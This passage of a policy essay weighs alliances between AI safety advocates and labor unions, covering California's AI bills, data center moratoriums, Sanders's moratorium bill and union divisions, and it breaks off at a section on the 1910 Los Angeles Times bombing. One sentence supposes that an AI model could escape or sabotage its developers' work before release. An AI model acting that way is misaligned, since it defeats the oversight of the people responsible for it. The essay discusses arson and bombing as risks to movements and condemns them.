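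Newsom signed both of the separate bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, next to its president, Fran Drescher, the union reported. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent to the use of a digital replica, and its companion, AB 1836, protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. When AB 2602 passed the legislature, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, called it "one of our top legislative priorities," according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

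Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". If so, it would make more sense to extend the bill to small models than to leave the large ones unregulated. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", words a union leader could also have used.

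It is hard to say how much the actors' support helped. Their letter reached Newsom after both houses had passed the bill by large majorities, so it can't be why the bill passed. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and a veto was likely; the union may have made it slightly less so. But Newsom could disappoint SAG-AFTRA over SB 1047 without much political risk because he had just given the union something it wanted more.

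### SB 53 and SB 7

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, calls its approach "very light-touch". The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The bill protects employees responsible for safety who report dangers.

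SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It does not forbid companies to release dangerous models, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in July that it does not require them to be able to shut their models down. Legislators later removed outside audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to meet objections, and Newsom signed the bill.

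Three labor organizations are on the committee's September list of supporters: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California (which represents service workers), and the Iron Workers' district council. All three had also backed SB 1047, according to that bill's sponsors. No union is on the list of opponents. SAG-AFTRA, the most famous union behind SB 1047, is on neither list, which is weak evidence that it had lost interest. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

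SAG-AFTRA was active on other bills in 2025. In March it announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill to make developers more open about the copyrighted material they use to train AI (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In October it thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

The unions that supported SB 53 got a little in return. The law creates a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and gives labor organizations three of the seats. The group must also recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public employees. That would benefit those employees, but it doesn't help workers such as call-center staff whose employers have bought chatbots.

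SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, might have helped that worker, at least if the employer also managed staff by software. EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a letter from supporters urging Newsom to sign the bill, says employers could have kept using automated systems but would have needed human oversight when those systems disciplined or fired people. The same rule would have covered "deactivation", in which a company cuts a worker off from the app that supplies the work.

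| Bill | Purpose | Labor support | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties, audits and liability for the largest AI models | SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and others | Veto |
| AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Control over digital replicas of performers | SAG-AFTRA | Signature |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports from developers | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Iron Workers | Signature |
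| SB 7 (2025) | Human oversight of automated discipline and firing | Unions | Veto |
| SB 683 (2025) | Protection of performers' likenesses | SAG-AFTRA | Signature |

In 2024 Newsom signed the actors' bills and vetoed the safety advocates' bill, SB 1047. In 2025 he signed the advocates' SB 53 and vetoed SB 7, which the wider labor movement wanted. The allies' interests did not conflict in either year; SB 53, for instance, does not make it easier to fire someone by algorithm. But Newsom could easily sign one ally's bills without the other's, and he mostly signed those that cost businesses little and vetoed the more demanding ones. SB 53 puts its main duties on a few rich companies, and Anthropic told the committee that it already followed similar practices. SB 7 would have affected any employer that let software discipline its staff. Five decisions by one governor with presidential ambitions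 are not much evidence, but they suggest that a safety–labor coalition would have to insist on passing both sides' bills together if it wanted both to become law.

Unions have already begun lobbying states on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, had started a task force to work with state lawmakers on AI. In Massachusetts the Teamsters wanted a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, and Oregon's nurses had won a ban on AI systems using the title of nurse. In February 2026 union leaders from several states came to Sacramento to press Newsom again. They wanted human review of automated discipline, 90 days' notice of layoffs due to AI and limits on workplace surveillance, according to Particle News. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, warned that union volunteers might not help Newsom run for president if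 he refused. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that no governor had done more to protect workers from AI "without killing jobs or innovation", according to Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’*.

None of these demands is about catastrophic risk. Unions can pursue them without AI safety advocates, who have few votes or volunteers to offer. The advocates therefore need an alliance more than the unions do, so they would be in a weak position to set conditions if some members of an allied union became militant.

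### Leicht's three options

Anton Leicht had predicted in February 2025 that AI safety advocates would face this choice. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he argued that job losses would come to dominate the politics of AI, because people notice when they or their friends lose work and vote accordingly, and politicians have long experience promising jobs. When the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, its backers talked about transforming science, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs.

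Leicht thought advocates had three options. One was to ally with workers threatened by AI, as they had over SB 1047. If a popular backlash against AI is coming, advocates who join early can get their demands into its program. The disadvantage is that officials who favor the technology industry, such as David Sacks, the White House's AI czar at the time, become much harder to convince that safety rules are compatible with progress.

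Advocates could instead ally with the industry. Many expect AI to bring enormous benefits if people can make it safe, which gives them something in common with the companies. The industry's political allies were also in power when Leicht was writing. But if voters turned against AI, the next government might abandon the safety agenda along with everything else the industry had supported.

Safety advocates could also stay neutral and offer technical proposals to both parties. This avoids both backlashes, but it may leave them with nobody willing to fight for them. Slowing AI development would be politically risky, and few politicians will take that risk for something unconnected to their own program. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because once one safety group has campaigned with a party or a union, opponents can cite it as proof that the others are partisan too.

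Leicht was writing about elections and legislation, not attacks. Violence by displaced workers would make each option riskier. Advocates who had allied with the workers would be easier to blame, while those who had allied with the industry would look more like the self-interested elite that some critics already take them for. Neutral advocates would face less of either risk, but they would have few allies to defend them if they were blamed anyway. They might well be, since a hostile newsletter writer who treats the whole movement as one organization could blame all of it on the basis of one group's joint letter with a union.

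California shows that the options can overlap. The unions and Anthropic are both on the SB 53 list, and Elon Musk and SEIU both supported SB 1047. Advocates could work with both labor and part of the industry because neither bill was about jobs. They would find it much harder to keep a union and an AI company behind a bill that made replacing workers expensive.

### The case against an alliance

Matthew Barnett argued against this kind of alliance in 2022, when artists were protesting AI-generated images. Some of Barnett's friends thought people worried about extinction should side with these "neo-luddites" to slow AI down. Barnett had some sympathy for the artists but thought the alliance would backfire.

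AI progress depends chiefly on computing power, data and algorithms, and Barnett argued that a law restricting one of them changes what kind of AI companies build as well as how fast they build it. If the artists won and Congress allowed companies to train AI only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain, computing power and algorithms would still improve. The resulting models might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and safety researchers could lose access to data they needed. Progress might jump suddenly if Congress later lifted the restriction, while leaving it in place might block a better law. Barnett concluded that because the artists do not share the fear of extinction, the rules they want would reduce that danger only by coincidence.

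Barnett allowed that helping vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules might be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Many AI safety advocates now believe it is that close, so Barnett's own exception makes the argument much weaker for them. A rule that made AI harder to control would still be bad, however soon powerful AI arrived.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to SB 1047, because the actors supported the advocates' bill and not the reverse. Problems would start if the union asked for support in return. AB 412 is about transparency and is very different from a ban on training with copyrighted work. But a later bill might go further, and advocates who had relied on the union's help would find it awkward to oppose.

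After the veto, Dean Ball raised a related worry. He thought many of the actors supported SB 1047 because they disliked AI in general, and that some even dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe. A governor may count their signatures whatever their motives, but those motives matter when legislators start to amend the bill. An ally who doesn't believe in catastrophic risk has little reason to fight for an audit requirement, and may be content with any law that burdens the companies.

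In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an early online discussion about organizing AI companies' employees, one participant pointed out that unions mainly serve their members, whose interests can differ sharply from everyone else's. A union at an AI company might therefore want the company to sell as much AI as possible. That is a fair point, but a union of workers being replaced by AI has the opposite interest.

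Leicht later objected to mass movements in general. In September 2025 he wrote that a popular AI safety movement would probably "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He also fears that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will drop the risk of extinction, the one concern nobody else is likely to press. Proposals that attract crowds, such as child safety laws or bans on new data centers, are not necessarily good policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that AI safety people and other opponents of AI can't even agree on how much data centers' water use matters.

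A 2025 survey by Seismic provides some evidence for Leicht's fear. It found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If a coalition sets its priorities by what its members care about most, it will concede on extinction risk first.

### The case for one

Supporters of a broad movement draw the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argue that if hardly anyone puts extinction first, advocates can't win a vote on it alone and need to attach it to an issue people do vote on. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the result. He called Leicht's view "anti-politics", and he thinks persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence.

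Unions can supply the numbers, since SEIU alone has nearly two million members. But the history of SB 1047 is less helpful to McCoy, because the advocates had organized constituencies on their side, including some of California's largest unions, and the governor still vetoed the bill.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, make the more fundamental argument that job loss belongs within AI safety. They cite a study that found a 21 percent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT came out, and a 17 percent fall in posts for image creation after AI image generators arrived. They also argue that people have some control over society because it depends on their work, so replacing them would weaken that control. They answer the objection that AI safety should concentrate on catastrophes, because the stakes are highest, by arguing that a catastrophe can also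 build up gradually as inequality and unrest wear down institutions.

This argument gives advocates a reason of their own to care about displaced workers, which would make an alliance more honest than a trade of favors. Many advocates do already worry that humans could lose control gradually. But the authors' recommendations would divide a coalition:

- They want better unemployment insurance, retraining and a role for workers in lobbying, all of which most AI safety advocates could easily support.
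- They want developers to pay royalties to the people whose work trains their models. This is milder than the restrictions Barnett feared, because companies could still use the data if they paid.
- They want open weights, which means publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run it. Many advocates consider this dangerous for the most powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

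Hazra and colleagues also doubt that slowing AI down would work, because development could move to other countries. So they and PauseAI could both say they want AI safety to take workers seriously, and still disagree about whether to pause AI and whether to publish it.

PauseAI's American organization handles such disagreements sensibly. Felix de Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer that it welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A translator who has lost work and a programmer who fears extinction can both demand a pause without settling whose reason is better. The SB 1047 alliance worked in much the same way, since the actors brought their own grievances without changing the bill's text. This approach protects the policy but not the group's reputation, because the translator and the programmer may have very different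 ideas about what to do if the demand fails.

### Radicals, and the price of careful language

Leicht also warned that a popular strategy would associate reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks confrontational allies can help or hurt. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked it. But in its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with making insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. This looks like a positive radical flank effect. Rogers adds that violence can bring down a whole movement, so the Insulate Britain case gives little reassurance about how arson would affect one.

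Organizations that want a mass audience therefore have to decide what their own people may say. The Center for AI Safety faced this decision over John Sherman's remark about burning down the labs. When it parted ways with him, it said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values.

With the decision, the Center lost a messenger from outside the field. Sherman wanted advocates to "run full speed ahead" toward people who were worried about their children or a nearby data center, and to recruit ordinary people to speak in their own communities. He has continued this work at other organizations, where he still uses fairly extreme language about AI. Cautious advocates may also have learned from the episode to avoid anyone who sounds angry. That would be a much greater loss if they hope to be heard by people who have just lost their jobs.

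Still, I think the Center was right. Anyone trying to link it to an arsonist would have needed only that one sentence from its own head of public engagement. Most listeners probably did not take Sherman literally, but he had described a specific crime against specific buildings. Advocates can forbid such talk and still let people be furious about layoffs or frightened of extinction.

Safety groups can enforce such a rule only on their own staff. The Center could part with Sherman because it employed him. If a union official said the same thing at a rally, an allied safety group could only object or leave the coalition. The union's members might have elected that official partly to be angry on their behalf.

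## Data center moratoriums: which part of the labor movement would be the ally

The labor movement is split over data centers, so a safety group that wants union allies has to choose which unions to work with. Nurses and professors have endorsed a national moratorium on building data centers, while electricians are lobbying against it. Advocates who take a side will lose some potential allies, and if they join local campaigns, they will enter the kind of dispute that preceded the Indianapolis shooting.

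### Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has probably done more than any other politician to combine job losses and extinction in a single demand. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he also met technology executives in California. He then told an audience at Stanford that this was the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country", according to *‘Slow this thing down’*. On March 25 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data center construction nationwide. More than 100 communities had already enacted their own moratoriums, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

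Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, plus other large sites with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips often need. Companies would have to stop building and upgrading these sites on the day the bill became law, even where construction was half finished. They could resume only after Congress had passed laws that expressly ended the ban and ensured that:

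- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the gains from AI, and the government has policies to prevent job displacement
- new data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies, do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and go ahead only if nearby communities agree.

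The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder to build the same data centers abroad.

A translator who has lost work could support the bill for its job protections, while an AI safety advocate could support it for its pre-release review. Its preamble quotes Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Congress would have to meet both sets of demands before construction resumed, so neither ally could easily drop out once its own demands were met, a safeguard that the coalition behind California's SB 1047 lacked.

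Sanders has separately worked on extinction risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a panel he held at the Capitol on April 29 with Chinese scientists, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules.

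### What the union leaders endorsed

On April 16, Sanders held a press conference at the Capitol with some of the most powerful people in American labor. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the speakers included its president, Randi Weingarten, along with Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants and Jamie Brown of National Nurses United. Sanders called for a moratorium. Shuler called the race to deploy AI "reckless and dangerous", and Fain compared the industry's promises to politicians' promises about NAFTA, the 1990s trade deal that many people blame for the loss of factory jobs (Shapero quotes him at length in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*).

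Among the union leaders, only Brown and Nelson explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Wilkins, in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, wrote instead that the leaders had presented a united opposition and renewed Sanders's call for a pause. Weingarten later told reporters, "We did not call for the moratorium," and said the teachers were deferring to the AFL-CIO.

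At their own convention in June, AFL-CIO delegates passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which attacks "Big Tech billionaires" in language similar to Sanders's. But they demanded that union members build and run data centers and that operators pay their fair share of energy and water costs. Shuler said "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there", according to Truthout (2026).

| Organization | Whom it represents | Position on a moratorium |
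|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Formally endorses Sanders's bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Professors | Formally endorses Sanders's bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | President wants a slowdown, but no formal endorsement as of June |
| AFSCME | Public employees | Affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local ones |
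| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers and others | Does not support one |
| AFL-CIO | 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers | Leaders oppose one |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Electricians | Asks members to lobby against one |

Truthout counts the flight attendants among the bill's backers, but Bloomberg Law interviewed Nelson and reported that the union had not formally endorsed it. More recently, in August, delegates of the public employees' union AFSCME approved *Data Centers* (2026), but its wording does not require local unions to act.

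### Why the building trades want the work

The strongest opposition to moratoriums comes from the building trades unions, whose members pour the concrete and install the wiring. Their umbrella group, North America's Building Trades Unions, represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports union officials' estimates that data centers account for at least 40 percent of members' working hours at the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half at the electricians' local around Washington, D.C. In southwestern Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' local that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centers need power plants.

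Nobody knows exactly how much data center construction is union work. A spokesperson for a contractors' association told Levy it was probably about one third, the same as for commercial construction in general. The plumbers' union says its members work on more than 90 percent of American data center projects, but a project counts toward that figure even if most of the other workers on the site are nonunion.

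Data centers still account for only 2.3 percent of national construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law. (*Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) gives nearly 30 percent, which is probably a share of some narrower category.) But private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers, fell nearly 8 percent in the year to June, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). An electrician who loses a data center job may therefore not find work at another site, and Sanders's bill would stop work on sites where electricians are already employed.

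The technology companies have treated these unions well. OpenAI announced a training partnership with the building trades in March, and a month later the unions announced a labor agreement for OpenAI's data center campus in Michigan. In return, the companies get allies who are willing to face angry residents at town hall meetings.

Those allies have been effective in state politics. Plautz reports that union opposition helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions but withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban, and the governor then vetoed the bill. Some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. Advocates may find it hard to win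 these unions over with concessions. Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to a bill to gain their support. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz, but she still had to pull the bill.

Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' union, defends the partnership by saying that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a good argument against a boycott by one union, since nonunion contractors would take the jobs, but not against a national moratorium, which would stop those contractors too. The better argument for McManus is that his members would lose work immediately, while the office workers a moratorium might protect would benefit later, if at all. Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, replies that a brief burst of construction jobs isn't worth the loss of many long-term ones.

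### White-collar unions, and members who object to their leaders

The unions that want a moratorium mostly represent people whose employers are buying AI. Brown says that hospital executives use it to push unsafe staffing levels and replace nurses' judgment. In AAUP's endorsement, the professors complain that universities are signing contracts worth millions with AI firms that admit their products have no defined educational use. In September, Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, argued in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of what they make possible. He was answering an official of the Washington electricians who had defended data centers in *The New York Times*.

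Workers who fear being replaced by AI do not always support a moratorium. The NewsGuild and the Writers Guild have instead used contracts to win terms such as oversight of AI in the workplace or advance notice before a company licenses their work to train models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. These terms do not take work away from the electricians who build data centers.

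Whether electricians should give up data center work depends on what a union is for. Arnet (2026), in *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*, contrasts unions that protect their own members' pay and conditions with a more radical tradition in which all workers share one struggle. Arnet also notes that white-collar workers did not always help when machines replaced factory workers, so electricians might be forgiven for enjoying their good fortune now. Fong (2026), in *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, doubts that the threat to unions is as large as writers assume. Fong calculates that if AI eliminated 30 percent of professional jobs, the share of American workers in unions would fall from 10 percent to 8.9 percent, which would hurt unions but not destroy them.

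Some members are angrier with their own leaders than with other unions. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a center that trains teachers to use AI. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that union leaders had made these decisions "without informed debate with union members". Trevor Griffey, an officer of one of the union's California locals, thinks the national union has put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organizing them. The professors' association endorsed the moratorium although it is affiliated with the teachers' union.

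A union's president may not speak for its members on AI. A safety group could find partners among the teachers even though Weingarten rejects a moratorium, but it would be taking sides in a fight inside the union.

### Signs of radicalization

These members want debate and more organizing, and neither demand is a step toward arson. The same is true of most of what looks radical in American unions. Labor Notes, a publication and organizing project with socialist roots, runs a conference every two years for people who want their unions to fight harder. Fanger (2026), in *The Troublemakers of the Labor Movement Are Still Fighting–and Winning*, counts 4,700 attendees at the June 2026 conference in Chicago and names AI among the threats they face. The achievements Fanger describes include a 41-day nurses' strike in New York and the first major meatpacking strike in decades, which are militant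 actions but not sabotage.

Strikes could also do more to slow AI than sabotage could. Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026) points out that data centers depend on gas turbines and transformers from a handful of plants in the American South. Workers there could delay many projects at once by striking, without damaging any property.

*Workers Vanguard*, the newspaper of a small Trotskyist group called the Spartacist League, makes a similar argument from the far left. Its *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026) argues that AI's importance to the United States gives the people who build and operate data centers "tremendous potential leverage", which they could use to win higher wages, organize the South and put the technology under the control of workers and communities. It also jokes that Americans have not agreed so widely on anything since Luigi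 Mangione showed them how much they all loathed healthcare bosses. The joke is in poor taste, given that prosecutors accuse Mangione of murder, but the strategy the article proposes relies on union power.

AI safety advocates would have no place in that strategy. The newspaper says companies use warnings that AI may kill everyone to convince the public that they are "too dangerous to fail". A union that moved toward these politics might become more hostile to both AI companies and safety advocates.

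The evidence of sabotage by workers is thin. Wilkins writes in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI, but doesn't say how many people were surveyed or what they were asked. An employee who ignores the company chatbot and one who corrupts its data might both report sabotage, though the first is merely refusing to use a tool. Surveys that don't separate the two can't show that workers are becoming militant.

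No union appears to have endorsed violence against AI companies or data centers. Levy does report a complaint of intimidation at a council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, but it was about unionists who supported a data center. A resident said they had "bullied a lot of people" on the way in.

Future attackers may not be union members. By Fong's figures, only 14.7 percent of workers in professional occupations belong to a union, so unions could restrain few of the professionals whom AI replaces.

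### Should a safety group back a moratorium?

A safety group that endorses Sanders's bill gains the nurses and the professors as allies, probably the flight attendants, and perhaps some public employees. It also joins a much larger number of environmental and community groups, including the coalition Food & Water Watch announced in June in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But it makes opponents of the electricians, the plumbers and most of the other building trades, and puts itself at odds with the AFL-CIO's leaders.

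Some opponents of moratoriums are already allies of AI safety advocates. The Iron Workers' district council in California backed both SB 1047 and SB 53, which took no work away from its members. In Hobart, Indiana, the president of an Ironworkers local thanked the city council for being "the adults in the room" at a meeting about an Amazon data center. A safety group will struggle to win ironworkers' support for rules on AI models while also asking them to give up their best source of work in years.

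That tradeoff might be worthwhile if a moratorium greatly reduced the risk of extinction. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but is best known for rebutting exaggerated claims about data centers' water and energy use, doubts that most moratoriums would. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knows, no local ban has yet stopped any of those sites. New restrictions would therefore mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while the most dangerous models kept improving.

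Multiplying Narayanan's figure by fifty gives a delay of about 10 to 21 days for a one-year ban in every state. This estimate is too crude to rely on, because some states matter far more than others and a shortage of computing power would get worse the longer it lasted. Still, it suggests that state bans are a very weak tool unless they spread widely and last for years.

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strong export controls, and Sanders's bill has both. AI would keep improving under the moratorium, because existing data centers would keep running and researchers could still find ways to get more out of them. But companies need more and more chips for training and experiments, and a national freeze would eventually limit both. The greatest safety benefit might come from the bill's condition for lifting the freeze, which is federal approval of AI products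 before release. Such approval would still miss some dangers, because a model could escape or sabotage its developers' work before its release.

The bill is also a long way from becoming law. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Democrats who may run for president have mostly avoided the idea. Candidates in the midterms were bolder, including Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who backed a one-year moratorium. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and on November 3 voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). So a safety group can back a moratorium without necessarily appearing to be part of the left.

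Popular support for blocking data centers doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of extinction. Masley notes that when pollsters let people explain in their own words why they oppose data centers, very few mention anything like AI safety. Masley also worries that voters will see a moratorium as the tough position and regulation of AI models as the soft one. A politician could then ban a few data centers, take credit for standing up to AI companies, and leave the models unregulated.

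Supporters can reply that the anger exists whether or not safety advocates like it, that somebody will decide how it is used, and that a group that stays away can't ask for model approval as part of the deal. This is a fair argument for Sanders's bill, which includes such a demand, but a much weaker one for a county ban whose supporters want quieter nights and lower electricity bills, because a county can't regulate AI models.

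Sanders and Casar's later bill looks like a better choice for most safety groups. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill restricts AI development directly, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The announcement names no union supporters, and the building trades might still object, because companies forbidden to train larger models would presumably order fewer data centers. But the bill would not immediately shut down construction sites. The AFL-CIO's delegates have also resolved to stop companies from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies", which gives safety groups a starting point for talks with them. However, the same resolution calls many AI products "fundamentally flawed", while safety advocates mostly fear that AI will become too capable.

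### If a local campaign turns violent

Suppose a safety group backs a campaign against a proposed data center in one county by signing the residents' letter, sending a speaker and paying for leaflets. The council approves the data center anyway, and a month later someone sets fire to the construction site.

The safety group would be in a worse position than the residents. The residents' complaints about noise or water are easy to understand, and few people would think they lead to arson. But a group that has told the same audience that AI may kill their children has made the kind of statement that accusers quoted after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Even if the arsonist cared only about the noise, a hostile commentator would be more likely to quote the group's speech than the leaflets about noise.

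The safety group's union allies would also be in trouble. A data center under construction is often a union workplace, and a fire there could kill a night guard or an electrician. The building trades could reasonably ask the nurses' union why it was campaigning alongside people who put other union members in danger. The nurses could defend their own record, but the simplest way to end the dispute would be to drop the safety group.

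An attack on a local official would do different damage, because a local campaign has to persuade officials. Afterward, officials might refuse to meet any opponent of the project, or meet opponents only with police in the room.

The group would then have to decide whether to keep supporting the moratorium. If a fire made it drop a policy it still thought right, anyone could end a campaign by setting a fire, including people who wanted to discredit it. The group would do better to condemn the attack the same day, as the residents of Martindale-Brightwood did after the shooting in Indianapolis. It should also tell the police whatever it knew and break with anyone in the campaign who made excuses for the fire. It could then keep arguing for the policy.

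That is easier for people defending their own neighborhood, because they would still have a data center next door and a reason to keep fighting it. The safety group would be risking its reputation for a delay that, by Narayanan's estimate, might last less than a day.

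## The 1910 Los Angeles Times bombing: what happened to a union's allies when its members turned violent

A safety group whose union partner turned to violence would be in roughly the same position as Job Harriman, a Socialist lawyer who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 1911 with the support of the city's unions. An official of the ironworkers' union had sent his brother to bomb the *Los Angeles Times*. The brothers pleaded guilty four days before the election, and Harriman, who had no known part in any bombing, lost by 34,000 votes.

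Harriman's case is an extreme one, because the union's own national officers were running the bombing campaign.

### Dynamite from union headquarters

The International Association of Bridge and Structural Iron Workers organized the men who built the steel frames of bridges and tall buildings. By 1906 the big steel companies were using spies and strikebreakers to drive unions out of their plants, and the Iron Workers' officers began using dynamite. Over about five years they blew up 110 ironworks, though the damage totaled only a few thousand dollars. Nobody had been hurt before the attack on the *Times*, according to PBS SoCal's *Red Flags Over Los Angeles, Part 2*. The employers knew who was responsible, because a member of the union's executive board was their paid spy.

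In June 1910, 1,500 metalworkers in Los Angeles went on strike for better pay. Local employers raised $350,000 to break the strike, the city council banned picketing, and police arrested 472 strikers. Even so, the lawful campaign was making progress before the bombing, and workers in the city had formed 13 new unions by September.

John McNamara, the Iron Workers' secretary-treasurer, sent his younger brother James to bomb the *Los Angeles Times*, whose publisher, Harrison Gray Otis, had spent twenty years fighting unions. On the evening of September 30, James left a suitcase with sixteen sticks of dynamite in an alley beside the *Times* building, near barrels of printer's ink. The bomb went off at 1:07 a.m. and set fire to gas in the building, killing 21 of the 115 people working there. James later confessed that he had meant to damage the building and scare its owners. An accomplice testified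 that James had boasted of wrenching off a gas valve before planting the bomb, which James denied.

### Gompers vouches for the brothers

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), condemned the bombing immediately. He also said that no union or union member could have been responsible, which he had no way of knowing.

The arrests made it easier to believe him. In April 1911 William Burns, a private detective who already worked for the steel employers when the mayor hired him, seized James McNamara and another bomber, Ortie McManigal, in Detroit. Burns held them for a week in a Chicago police sergeant's house, where McManigal confessed. He then had John McNamara arrested at a union board meeting in Indianapolis and sent toward California within thirty minutes, without a lawyer. A jury had acquitted a miners' leader in a similar case a few years earlier, so many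 unionists thought this was another frame-up.

John assured Gompers that he was innocent, and Gompers believed him. The AFL asked unions for 25 cents per member, hired the famous labor lawyer Clarence Darrow, sold badges and produced a film about John called *A Martyr to His Cause*. In *The McNamara Case*, Gompers (1911) appealed for money "to secure a fair and impartial trial", which was defensible whether or not the brothers were guilty. But the campaign also declared the brothers innocent. PBS SoCal describes buttons that read "McNamaras Innocent – Vote for Harriman".

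As one of the brothers' lawyers, Harriman was more closely tied to the case than any other politician. In the short run this probably helped him. *No Make-Believe Class Struggle* (Johnson 2000) describes a Labor Day march of more than 20,000 people who stopped to cheer outside the jail. Gompers had disliked socialism for years, but the case brought him to Los Angeles to endorse Harriman, a Socialist. Harriman came first in the October 31 primary with 20,183 votes. Mayor George Alexander, a reformer with middle-class support, received 16,790, and a third candidate received 8,191.

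### The guilty pleas

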